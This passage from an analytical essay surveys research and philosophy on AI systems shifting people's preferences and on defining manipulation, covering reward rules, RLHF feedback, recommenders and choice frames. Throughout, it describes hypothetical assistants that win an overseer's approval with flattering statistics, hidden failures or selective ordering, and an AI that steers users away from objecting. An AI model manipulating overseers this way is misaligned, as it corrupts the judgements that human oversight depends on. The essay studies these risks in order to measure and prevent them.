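| Natural shifts reward | The one he would have had at that step if the AI had done nothing | Leave alone | Influence |
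| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the AI must not alter how his preferences evolve | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Influence |
| Privileged reward | That of one cognitive state the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | That of every state he could reach, none of which may prefer inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone |

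Initial reward corresponds to the prior baseline, and it seems safe because an AI can't raise its score by changing later preferences, which don't count. It works for Bob only because he starts as a sceptic. If he started as a believer, the AI would keep him one, and if he lost his belief, the AI would convert him back against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every few months may not help, because if the AI has preserved his old opinions, he will repeat them.

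Lock-in matters particularly for preferences that people form by doing things. The researchers imagine a cooking game in which a player comes to enjoy whichever task she performs. At first she likes only delivering plates. A robot that serves her initial preferences has a reason to stop her from picking up an onion, because she might come to like it. Optimizing initial reward also doesn't reliably prevent influence. In Derek's case, the AI serves his first preference by pushing him into a life that he then scores at −10 a step.

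Final reward has the opposite fault. It uses the +100 that the converted Bob gives his own conversion, not the −100 he originally gave it. An unconverted Bob would give inaction +10, so the AI needs only one step to gain from converting him.

Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF is closest to final reward, because a rater reads a whole answer before judging it and so judges it after it has influenced her. To fit this into the model, they treat each token (a word or part of a word) as a step and assume that the rater starts every answer in the same state. They admit that this stretches the idea of preference change. If each whole answer counts as one step, RLHF looks more like myopic reward. The token version seems more useful here, because any persuasion happens before the rating. It also explains why developers can't simply drop final reward. An overseer should read a plan before she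 rates it, and a rule that excluded everything she learned from reading it would exclude good reasons too.

Natural shifts reward avoids holding people to their initial preferences, since it lets their preferences develop as they would have without the AI. But it doesn't reward the AI for helping someone develop better preferences than those, and an AI optimizing it would still push Derek into poetry, because his ambition would have persisted if the AI had done nothing. Constrained real-time reward forbids that push directly, but in most of the examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

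Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, permits influence if every possible version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI picks one that no other can improve on for one version without being worse for another. Over three steps, natural Bob scores inaction at 30. Each exposure replaces a +10 with a −100, so he scores any policy that includes one at least 110 points below inaction, and it fails. Believing Bob would score three exposures at 300 and inaction at −300, but natural Bob's objection is enough to rule the exposures out.

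The rule does sometimes allow action. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, but prefers either career to staying stuck, and would still think so after becoming a cook or a teacher. The AI may therefore encourage either one. Such agreement is probably rare, because the AI also needs the consent of everyone it could turn the person into, even by manipulation. If a scare story could make the clinic's overseer distrust all computers, that version of her could veto the database move. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes the test, and they expect the rule to recommend it often in practice.

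### The same numbers with a happier story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Her scores are the same as Bob's, and each action changes her state exactly as it changes his.

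Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. A rule that uses only the mathematical description of each case can't do both, because the two descriptions are identical. Carroll and colleagues accept that nudging Diana might be paternalistic, but their argument requires only that the right answer could differ between the cases.

One possible reply is that the description omits a relevant difference: Bob ends up with false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues agree that the description is incomplete but doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant. The reply works well where beliefs are at stake, since a designer could add their accuracy to the model. It helps less if the clinic's overseer becomes more tolerant of risk to patient records, because two people could agree on every fact about the database and still disagree about whether she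 had changed for the better. A comparison with the do-nothing policy can show how much she changed, but someone still has to judge whether the change was an improvement.

### Penalties, paths and budgets

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) applies the comparison to systems that choose what users see. The researchers trained a model to predict, before a recommender was deployed, how users' preferences would respond to it. They then penalised recommenders for moving users away from "safe shifts". They judged safety against either the preferences users started with or those they would have developed if shown random recommendations.

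In simulations, the penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts. The researchers could also check their estimates against the simulated users' actual preferences, and the estimates ranked the recommenders correctly. This check isn't possible with real users. The researchers suggest that we can have some confidence in a model if it predicts what users will do, but they also have to assume how preferences produce choices. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, a model can predict every choice correctly and still be wrong about what the person wants.

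Random recommendations are a convenient baseline because nobody selected them to change the user. But they may still change users if people come to like whatever they happen to see. Social media researchers have also compared ranking algorithms with posts in reverse chronological order, with other algorithms and with no platform at all. An algorithm's measured influence depends on the baseline they choose.

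A penalty lowers the agent's score for influencing people, whereas the path-specific objectives that Farquhar and colleagues propose are meant to leave it nothing to gain from doing so. They remove the agent's *instrumental control incentive*. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an informal test for this incentive: if the agent could set some part of the world separately from everything else its action affects, would the choice matter to its score? For the clinic's assistant, the choice of how much risk the overseer tolerates clearly would matter.

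A path-specific objective ignores effects that pass through a delicate part of the world, here the overseer's attitude to risk. Suppose the designer compares each edit of the clinic's draft with leaving it unchanged, and that effects add up. One edit raises the rating by 2 points by fixing a small fault, and by another 3 by adding reassuring language that makes the overseer more tolerant of risk. A second edit raises the rating by 3 points by fixing a larger fault, and doesn't change her attitude. An ordinary agent prefers the first edit, by 5 points to 3. An agent with the path-specific objective ignores the 3 points gained through her attitude, so it prefers the second edit, by 3 points to 2.

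The agent might still change the overseer's attitude by accident, so Carroll and colleagues define influence by what happens to the person rather than by what the agent gains. Designers also need to know how the overseer would have rated each edit if her attitude had developed without the agent's influence, but nobody observes that rating.

Kanwal and Tran accept that influence will happen and set a budget for it. Their *bounded influence* constraint compares the preferences expected at each time t under the AI's policy, π, with those expected under a baseline policy, π_0. With d as a measure of distance, the gap is

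Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π_0])

The gap must not exceed δ_max at any time, and the sum of the gaps must not exceed B. The baseline may be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others, such as education.

The choice of baseline can decide whether the AI stays within its budget, B. Suppose we measure the overseer's risk tolerance on a scale from 0 to 10 at three meetings, and with the AI it is 5, 6 and 7. With no help it would have stayed at 4, so the gaps are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. With a human adviser it would have been 5, 6 and 6, so the gaps add up to 1. If B is 3, the AI is over budget by the first baseline and within it by the second.

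The constraint can also miss influence. If the AI is equally likely to raise her tolerance by 2 or lower it by 2, her expected tolerance doesn't change and the gap is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition compares whole distributions, so it would count this as influence. The constraint also treats a true warning the same as flattery that moves her equally far, since both count equally toward its limit. Kanwal and Tran partly address this with a separate constraint that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences must not grow. They also concede that a no-intervention baseline is a poor guide when someone is already heading for harm, as in addiction.

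All these comparisons depend on when the baseline is taken. Suppose the assistant has worked with the overseer for six months and has gradually made her more tolerant of risk. An auditor who starts today will take her present tolerance as θ_0. If the assistant now does nothing, her tolerance may well stay the same, and the auditor will find no influence. To detect the change, the auditor would need a baseline from six months ago, and perhaps nobody recorded her tolerance then.

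### When the person is judging the AI's own output

The do-nothing comparison works best for preferences that would exist without the AI. Bob has views about conspiracy theories whether or not a recommender shows him any. But if the clinic's assistant had done nothing, the overseer would have had no plan to rate, so there is no do-nothing rating to compare with her 8. The same is true of most human feedback on language models, because raters judge what the model wrote.

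The DR-MDP seems to provide a baseline. Each reward function covers actions the AI has not yet taken, so the overseer in her initial state, θ_0, already has a score for any plan the assistant might write. One could compare that score with the one she gives after reading the plan.

It is unclear how anyone could obtain the score she would give the plan at θ_0, before reading it. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever a state-of-the-art method would learn about how she currently evaluates things. To learn how she evaluates this plan, the method has to show it to her, and reading it moves her to a new state, θ_1, so the score she gives belongs to θ_1. If she constructs her preference while reading, she may have had no score at θ_0, only a concern for patients and a dislike of disruption from which she could have constructed several different scores. The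 DR-MDP lets preferences change over time but assumes that they are complete at every moment, and Slovic's evidence counts against that assumption.

The difficulty is confined to the output itself, because no one can remove the draft's wording and still have the same draft to rate. Other influences can be removed. The overseer's 4, for example, is a rating of the draft without the assistant's later explanation. An experimenter could likewise have people rate the same draft without compliments, earlier conversations or a recommended score.

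A baseline is easier to define for recommender systems because the songs and articles already exist. A random selection still gives the user something to judge, whereas a language model writes the items it delivers. Even so, a recommender has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, which they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary. They also advise more caution about influence where it is especially hard to say what doing nothing would mean.

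### Substitutes for doing nothing

One substitute is a *reference policy*, some other system that does the same task. Suppose the overseer rates the reference system's plan 5 and the assistant's plan 8. The 3-point difference could come from a safer plan, more persuasive writing or both, so the comparison needs a separate measure of quality, like the answer keys that Wen and colleagues used. The reference system may also have faults. If it is last month's version of the same assistant, and developers trained both on ratings from the same people, both may have learned to quote the flattering percentage. The comparison would then show only how much more persuasive the assistant had become in a month, and would not reveal the fault that both versions share.

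A human adviser can serve as the baseline while the plan stays fixed. The overseer's colleague in the IT department reads the assistant's plan and explains it to her in his own words. People have long experience of judging human advice, which makes this baseline easier to defend than a reference model. However, he may not know that the old database will keep running for a month, and if he leaves that out, a true and useful fact will count as the AI's influence. Giving him the assistant's notes would solve this, but then the assistant has chosen what he says. The measured influence also depends on the adviser. The same assistant would look restrained compared with the database company's salesman and pushy compared with a cautious auditor, just as Google DeepMind's AI looked less persuasive compared with the cards with users' reviews.

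The third possibility is to have someone restate the plan in a fixed, neutral form that lists the steps, the known risks and the repair rate stated both ways. For factual plans this seems the best of the three, because it changes the wording and little else. If the overseer gives the neutral version 7 and the assistant's version 8, the assistant's wording probably raised the score by about a point. But a neutral text still has an order and a length, which can affect a judgement, as the layout of Isoni and colleagues' price lists did. Stating a figure both ways may not lead the overseer to a settled judgement either, since Kahneman's respondents saw both descriptions of the disease programmes and could not say which answer to keep. The restated plan will also omit anything the assistant left out, such as a slower and safer way to move the records.

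These substitutes can be more useful together. Suppose the overseer gives 8 to the assistant's version, 5 to the reference system's plan, 6 after hearing her colleague and 7 to the neutral version. An auditor could then say that the assistant's version scored 1 to 3 points higher than the alternatives, without deciding which alternative was uncorrupted. The comparison would not show whether the assistant's version deserved the extra approval.

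Some outputs have no neutral version. When someone asks an AI for a condolence letter or for comfort after a bad day, she judges the response mostly by its wording. A plain list of the letter's contents, or a letter written by a friend, would be a different thing to judge. Researchers could learn little from her rating of either about how she would have judged the original without its effect on her, because that effect is what she asked for.

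## What manipulation is, and whether defining it requires a baseline

People often recognise manipulation without knowing what the victim would otherwise have preferred. If a father plays on his daughter's guilt until she cancels a trip, many of us would call him manipulative even if she had been undecided about going. Philosophers have looked for what such cases have in common. A definition that needs no baseline could also apply to an overseer who forms her preference only as she answers, and to outputs such as condolence letters, which have no neutral version for comparison.

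*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; 2026 revision) groups most definitions of manipulation by whether they describe it as bypassing reason, tricking people, or pressuring them. In its running example, Irving wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. He might charm her, exaggerate, nag, or make her doubt her own judgement. Because Tonya already has a plan, it is easy to see that Irving has changed something, but the definitions differ in whether they require a prior plan.

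### Bypassing reason or making it worse

Suppose subliminal messages worked as well as people once feared, and a message too brief to notice could make Tonya buy a drink. We could tell that the message had bypassed her reasoning without knowing which drink she would have bought otherwise. But a definition of manipulation limited to such cases would exclude everything Irving does, because Tonya thinks about his nagging and exaggerations before she gives in.

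A broader definition, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, covers Irving but also a lot of innocent behaviour. It would include showing a smoker a graphic anti-smoking picture that may give them no new information, and wearing a smart suit to an interview, which reveals little about what the candidate is like on an ordinary day. We could exempt appeals to emotion that help people see their reasons, but we would then have to decide which appeals those are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

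Other philosophers think manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse but need not bypass it. Massimo Renzo, for example, defines it as deliberately interfering with someone's efforts to respond to the reasons she has. To apply this definition, we need to know her reasons but not what she would have preferred. In the clinic, the harm that a damaged allergy record could do is a reason for caution, whatever rating the overseer would have given. It is harder to say how many hours of disruption that reason outweighs. If the answer depends on the overseer's priorities, and she is still forming them, Renzo's definition needs a baseline too.

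### Tricks and pressure

In 1996, Robert Noggle proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that apply to them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. When Shakespeare's Iago convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful, Othello's belief is false and his rage doesn't suit the facts. We can tell this without knowing how he would have felt about her if Iago had said nothing.

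Some similar definitions do refer to the person's existing preference. Robert Goodin tests whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the person's presumed will. Under Gregory Whitfield's definition, the manipulator must push someone away from what he thinks she wants, using methods that let him deny doing so. It is unclear what either implies if she has no preference yet and the manipulator knows this. Yet using trickery to give someone a preference seems no better than using it to replace one she already had.

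Nagging and emotional blackmail can work without any trick. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Recognising this as pressure does require a baseline, because we assume that a patient would not normally lose her physician's goodwill by refusing a drug. But that baseline concerns how physicians treat patients, and we can apply it without knowing what this patient would have preferred.

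Noggle (2026), in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation*, discusses a theory from his 2025 book that treats both tricks and pressure as ways of inducing a mistake. A trick gives the victim a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure gets her to act against her own better judgement, which philosophers call *akrasia*. For pressure, the theory therefore does need a preference that the person acts against. The patient has one if she has already concluded that she shouldn't take the drug. If the physician's displeasure affects her while she is still deciding, it may shape her judgement instead of overriding it. She would then be acting on her judgement, and the theory would need some other reason to call her choice a mistake.

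### Hidden influence and indifference to reasons

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. They think covertness matters because people can take into account the influences they notice. Their definition depends on how the influence works, so it applies whether or not the person's preference was settled beforehand.

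Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is completely open. In one of his examples, borrowed from Anne Barnhill, a father plays on his daughter's guilt by repeatedly telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, and he hides nothing. In another, from Moti Gorin, an office worker openly tempts a recovering alcoholic to drink so that she will lose a promotion to him. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who seem to use guilt or temptation openly have usually tried to hide it and failed. Their explanation doesn't fit the office worker, who makes no secret of his aim.

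*Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) sets out an alternative, the *indifference view*, on which an influence is manipulative if it serves a purpose but its method wasn't chosen to show people their reasons. Nobody has to intend the manipulation. A recommender system that picks the next video to keep people watching meets the definition, because its choice doesn't depend on whether they have any reason to watch. Klenk would also count a politician as manipulative if she gives voters sound arguments only because she expects them to work.

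Klenk suggests testing for manipulation by comparing the method used with the one someone trying to reveal reasons would have chosen. This counterfactual is about the influencer's conduct, so an auditor could apply the test without knowing the overseer's preferences. An assistant designed to show her the reasons for and against its plan would probably state both the 95 per cent success rate and the 5 per cent failure rate. If the assistant states only the success rate because overseers reward that, it is manipulative on this view, even if she would have given the plan an 8 anyway.

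RLHF favours whatever people rate highly, so under this definition even a model's clearest explanations might count as manipulation, like the politician's sound arguments. Klenk accepts that it is a challenge to avoid such a broad verdict on generative AI, and that he needs to specify what revealing reasons involves. His view may also be too lenient towards sincere people. A conspiracy theorist who wants everyone to see the evidence as he does isn't indifferent to reasons, however badly he misleads people.

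### Every question has a frame

Patients seem more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die. A surgeon has to give one description or the other, or give both and put one first. Some defenders of nudges, subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, infer that choosing a frame deliberately isn't manipulative, because some frame is inevitable.

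The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse what Jones did. The example is a good reply to the defenders of nudges, but Jones's rival already wanted to stay on the train. A patient may have no preference about the operation until she hears one of the descriptions, so the example doesn't tell a well-meaning surgeon which description to use.

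Framing effects are a problem for any definition that judges only the method. If they bypass conscious reasoning, then every question about an unfamiliar trade-off does so to some extent, including an auditor's question about whether the assistant manipulated the overseer. Susser and colleagues distinguish nudges by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit people's weaknesses or correct for them. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because labels encourage people to stop and think. They say putting healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, though its benefits may justify it.

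To call a nudge a correction, we have to know which choice is less biased. That is easy enough when someone has misread a label, but much harder when a client chooses a safer bet over a long shot yet puts a higher price on the long shot. If an adviser asks her to price the bets instead of choosing between them, or the reverse, he may be exploiting a bias or correcting one, and his method is the same either way. If we condemn him only when he picks the question for his own benefit, we can still judge him by his aim. But that test doesn't help an adviser without such an aim decide which question to ask.

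### Four features of manipulation by an AI

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features that might help define manipulation by an AI whose designers didn't intend it.

| Feature | What it asks | Does it need the person's preference without the AI? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Would influencing people increase the system's reward in training? | No | A system may fail to act on an incentive, or influence people without one |
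| Intent | Does the system seem to plan how its behaviour will serve its objective? | No | Researchers have no agreed way to measure it |
| Covertness | How unaware is the person of the way the system is trying to change her? | No | People may misunderstand the system, and asking them can prompt a "yes" |
| Harm | Has the influence made her worse off? | Often | Deciding what counts as worse requires a value judgement |

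Defining manipulation in terms of harm can bring back the problem of choosing a baseline. Under one definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. If people would have become more polarised without the system, it isn't obvious that keeping them less polarised harms them.

A definition of manipulation that leaves out harm is too broad if it then counts all intentional influence, such as a program choosing maths exercises for pupils. Leaving out intent is also a problem because the definition may then count accidents, as when a system that tries actions at random once does something covert and harmful.

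Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that an influence the person knows about is persuasion if she meaningfully assents to it and coercion if she doesn't. The father's guilt trip seems to be neither, since his daughter doesn't welcome it but can still go to New York.

Defining manipulation by incentive, intent and covertness alone would avoid the need for a preference baseline, but it may not distinguish between two cases that we want to judge differently. Suppose one assistant quietly puts the most serious risk at the top of its plan so that the overseer will notice it, and another quietly puts it at the bottom so that she won't. Both may have learned that the order affects her rating, and she may be equally unaware of that effect in both cases. To object only to the second assistant, we have to consider whether the order helps her see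 her reasons.

### Explaining and manipulating with the same facts

The two assistants might both tell the truth. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a traveller about real recent plane crashes to keep him from flying. In 2019, Stuart Armstrong argued that we may not be able to tell from an AI's behaviour alone whether it is explaining or manipulating. An AI that honestly wants to inform someone has to simplify. It leaves out some arguably relevant details, emphasises what will help her understand and plays down what would confuse her. A clever manipulator does the same. Requiring the AI to tell the whole truth doesn't solve this, because it can still manipulate people by choosing the order of the facts.

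Armstrong concluded that the only difference seems to be whether the person ends up understanding the situation better. But rewarding an AI for this gives it a reason to aim for particular mental states, which is part of what makes manipulation worrying. One commenter objected that teachers also aim for understanding and manage to measure it. Armstrong replied that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so we rely partly on our values to tell education from indoctrination. That may be true of a whole education, but we hardly need values to test whether the overseer knows that the old database will keep running for a month.

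Another comment described a case in which someone's beliefs improve but her choice gets worse. She wants as much money as possible and has to choose between two slot machines, a set-up researchers call a two-armed bandit.

| | Machine A | Machine B | Better machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average payout | 1/2 | 2/3 | B |
| What she believes at first | 1 | 2 | B |
| What she believes after seeing many payouts from B | 1 | 2/3 | A |

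At first she overestimates both machines but ranks them correctly, so she plays B. Somebody then shows her many real payouts from B and none from A. Her estimate for B is now right and her estimate for A is unchanged, so her beliefs are more accurate overall. But she switches to A and loses 1/6 per play on average.

It may not take much evidence to mislead her. Suppose she updates by Bayes' rule, her initial uncertainty about B has a variance of 1, and individual payouts also have a variance of 1. Four payouts averaging 2/3 would lower her estimate for B to (2 + 4 × 2/3)/5, or about 0.93, which is below her estimate for A.

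The commenter argued that doing this deliberately should count as manipulation. If so, an influence can improve someone's understanding and still be manipulative. On Klenk's view, it is also manipulation if whoever picked the payouts wasn't trying to show her which machine to play. She could recover by continuing to play, because she would learn that A also pays less than she thought. But the clinic moves its records only once, so an overseer who hears only about the faults of one database may never discover that she rejected the better one.

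Even without a preference baseline, we can call her switch to A a worse choice, because she wants money and each machine has a true average payout. The clinic's trade-off has no such figures.

### Whether the distinction rests on a mistake about free will

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that the ordinary idea of manipulation is confused. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the action back to Bob's will, not Ahmed's. Byrnes thinks this treats a person's will as something nothing else causes, when biology and circumstances cause what people want, so the chain of causes never stops at anyone's will. He adds that people tend to say "counsel" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they don't.

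This picture works well enough for people, but Byrnes expects it to constrain an AI less as the AI gets better at predicting them. Such an AI might see people as systems that respond predictably to whatever it does. Even if it wanted to avoid manipulation, it could gradually shift people's norms towards its own goals and regard this as helpful counsel. Byrnes is discussing a hypothetical AI with motivations like a human brain's, and he declines to say whether the argument applies to language models.

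One commenter replied that we can describe manipulation without appealing to free will. Someone has preferences, another party with different preferences tells her something false, and she acts on it in a way that serves the other party. This description uses only beliefs, preferences and their causes, and it seems a good answer to the claim that the concept of manipulation must be confused. But it takes her preferences as given, so it doesn't help when she is still forming them.

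Byrnes also considers several ways to replace the ordinary idea. In 2024, Max Harms suggested penalising an AI for any difference between a person's values and the values she would have had if it had done nothing. Harms admitted that this would discourage good advice as well as manipulation. Byrnes thought the problem was worse than that, because even a plain fact can change what someone wants. Harms replied that he meant basic values, not plans. The AI could tell him that a shop is closed, which would change his plan to go there, but it shouldn't tell him harrowing stories about pigs that change how much he cares about them. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated his objection, though he still doesn't know how to give such an abstract goal to the kind of AI he studies.

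Harms's distinction works well for the shop, but constructed preferences don't fit it neatly. How much risk the overseer accepts depends on facts about the clinic as well as what she cares about, so it isn't clear whether an AI that influences how much she accepts is changing a plan or a basic value.

Byrnes is more sympathetic to the idea that an AI should inform people without caring what they conclude, but he rejects it because explaining something new and surprising requires caring about the result. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and looks for a clearer way to put it. Byrnes expects an AI without that concern to be incomprehensible or unhelpful.

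One could reply that the AI should care whether people understand but not what they then decide, though Byrnes thinks that beliefs and desires are too closely connected for this to work. Another commenter proposed a similar rule, under which an AI may help people understand the considerations relevant to a task but should ignore the effects of their new beliefs. The clinic's assistant could then make sure that the overseer understands the repair rate without considering whether she will approve the plan, which would remove its reason to flatter the plan.

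### Whether a workable notion must exist

John Wentworth, replying to Byrnes, argued that some workable notion of non-manipulation must exist because intelligence depends on it. A general intelligence solves big problems by dividing them into smaller ones and assigning a part of itself to each. Any part could do its job more easily by taking over the others, but if the parts kept doing this, the system would get little done. Wentworth infers that a capable system needs some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. He guesses that there is a natural solution and that people may already use it without being able to describe it.

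Wentworth and Byrnes discussed someone who has to dry a sweater before going out. Wentworth thinks the part of her mind working on the sweater might take attention away from her other goals for the evening, and that people do sometimes lose sight of a larger goal in this way. Byrnes doubts that minds have such separate parts. He thinks the larger goal stays in the background, as the rest of a painting does when you look at one corner of it.

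Wentworth calls his argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it doesn't show what the solution is. Even if he is right, the solution may not apply to people who are still forming a preference. Taking over the part that dries the sweater means replacing the goal that the rest of the system gave it, but the overseer may not yet have a goal for the assistant to replace.

Others accept that manipulation has no sharp boundary but still find the idea useful. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that no set of conditions defines manipulation. An influence is more or less manipulative depending on features such as exploiting a psychological weakness or lacking transparency, and some influences are clearly manipulative while others clearly are not. Armstrong also thought that explanation clearly differs from extreme manipulation, so banning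 extreme practices might help. An auditor could therefore object when an assistant hides a failed trial run, even before deciding whether a flattering percentage counts as manipulation.

A vague boundary is less useful against a system that searches for ways around it. Two commenters on Byrnes's essay imagined an AI that wants a future full of pink ponies but must not do anything its user would consider manipulation. One thought this rule would be good enough, because the user could ask the AI to report borderline cases and tell it to stop. The other expected the AI to find whatever produced the most ponies without provoking an objection, which might include steering the user away from asking. Training on ratings could have a similar effect, because marking down obvious flattery would leave the flattery that overseers don't notice.

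### Changes that people direct themselves

Nora Ammann starts from the premise that people's values change, and asks which changes are legitimate. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement counts against rules that favour doing nothing.

*The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays by Ammann, illustrates the difference between legitimate and illegitimate value change with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs to make its members love it. Finley becomes obsessed after a recommender system recommends many jazz videos. Ammann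 judges each change by how far the person directed it and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel's change is largely legitimate, Elsa's is largely illegitimate, and Finley's has elements of both.

We can apply this standard without knowing whether Daniel would have come to love jazz some other way, or whether loving jazz is good. It also suits preferences that are still forming, since Daniel began with only an inkling that jazz might be worth his time. But Ammann explains Elsa's loss of control partly by saying that the cult manipulated her, so we can't use legitimacy to define manipulation without an independent account of what the cult did wrong.

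The standard may also exclude changes that people have good reason to want. One commenter compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might sensibly commit to such a change even though she couldn't interrupt it. Ammann accepted that her standard would sometimes rule out good changes, but thought that giving it up would risk much worse outcomes.

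Daniel had weeks in which he could have stopped going to concerts, while the clinic's overseer may rate a plan within minutes. She could still direct the process by asking for the repair rate in the other form or waiting a day before answering, but only if she realises the wording might be influencing her.

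## Standards for judging influence when preferences are not fixed

Ammann's standard concerns how a person's values changed. A developer also has to decide which judgement to act on when an overseer gives different ones. Economists face the same problem. They usually judge a policy by whether it gives people what they prefer, and they infer preferences from choices, so they need another standard if choices change with the wording of a question. Some economists and philosophers rely only on the choices that stay the same when the wording changes, while others stop using preferences as the standard.

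### What survives every way of asking

In some choices, a person's answer depends on features that an outsider judging her welfare would consider irrelevant, such as the order of the information or a number she has just seen. Economists call such features frames. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. They write this as

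x P\* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every menu X that contains both x and y, and every frame d

where C(X, d) is the set of options she is willing to choose from menu X in frame d. Bernheim and Rangel respect choices because they are choices, not because they reveal something else. Their rule therefore doesn't require her to have had a preference before she answered.

We can apply it to the client who chooses a safer bet over a long shot but puts a higher price on the long shot. Suppose that when the agent asks for prices, the client gets whichever bet she prices highest. We then add a third bet with the same odds as the long shot but a top prize of $5 instead of $16.

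| Bets on offer | What she gets when asked to choose | What she gets when asked for prices |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet, long shot | Safer bet | Long shot |
| Safer bet, third bet | Safer bet | Safer bet |
| Long shot, third bet | Long shot | Long shot |
| All three | Safer bet | Long shot |

She never ends up with the third bet when another is available, so the rule ranks the other two above it. It doesn't rank the safer bet and the long shot against each other. An agent that got her the third bet would clearly have served her badly. But an agent that asked for prices because the long shot was easier to get would have got her an acceptable bet.

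Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking has no cycles, so nobody can use it as a money pump, however inconsistent a person's choices are. They also prove that any rule that ranks a pair theirs leaves unranked would sometimes overrule a choice the person would make. Their ranking is close to the ordinary one when frames have little effect, so it leaves the most pairs unranked where people construct their preferences most.

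Adding frames can only remove rankings. If a threat would make the client take the third bet, and we count the threat as a frame, the third bet no longer ranks below the others. Someone therefore has to decide which frames to leave out. Bernheim and Rangel suggest leaving out situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker", but an auditor who wants to use the rule to identify manipulation would have to identify manipulation before applying it. Carroll and colleagues' rule that every reachable self must agree has a similar weakness.

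A narrower test, which Bernheim and Rangel develop further, is whether the person misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of a car because they looked only to the left, and we don't conclude that they wanted to. By this test, we can ignore what the client chooses after hearing a false claim that the seller of the safer bet never pays out. But she understands the bets equally well when choosing and when pricing, so the test doesn't determine which answer to follow. Asking her doesn't help either, because her reply would be another choice in another frame, and we could ask whether to follow that one too.

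It can also be hard to say what counts as a misunderstanding. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi asked people to value the same investment described in two ways. For example, one description might be that $100 will become $200 in ten years, and the other that it will earn about 7.2 per cent a year, compounded. If someone gave different values and didn't understand compound interest, they treated her answer to the first description as correct. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, objects that the two descriptions are like two languages, neither more correct than the other. He also doubts that an ordinary person values an investment by working out its cash flow and then discounting it. His doubt seems right, but she can at least see from the first description how much money she will get.

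### What consistent choosers prefer

To apply Bernheim and Rangel's rule, we need to know what each person would choose in every frame. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much we can learn by observing each person only once, if frames are assigned at random.

Suppose that 70 per cent of overseers choose plan X over plan Y when they hear X's advantages first, and 40 per cent do so when they hear its drawbacks first. Assume that hearing the advantages first never turns anyone against X. Then the 40 per cent who choose X despite hearing the drawbacks first would choose it either way. Similarly, 30 per cent choose Y even after hearing X's advantages first, so they would always choose Y. The remaining 30 per cent follow the frame. Among the consistent choosers, the share who prefer X is

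0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30) ≈ 0.57

A developer who pooled equal numbers of answers from both frames would get 55 per cent. Pooling pulls the result towards 50 per cent because people who follow the frame add equally to both answers.

The calculation assumes that people who choose consistently choose what they prefer. It would fail if something in both versions, such as a confident tone, misled them in the same direction. It also assumes that nobody reacts against the frame. If some people do, up to 30 per cent of overseers could be contrarians who choose Y after hearing the advantages first and X after hearing the drawbacks first. At that maximum, only 10 per cent would always choose X, nobody would always choose Y, and the other 60 per cent would follow the frame. The share of all overseers who prefer X could then be anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent, compared with 40 to 70 per cent if there are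 no contrarians.

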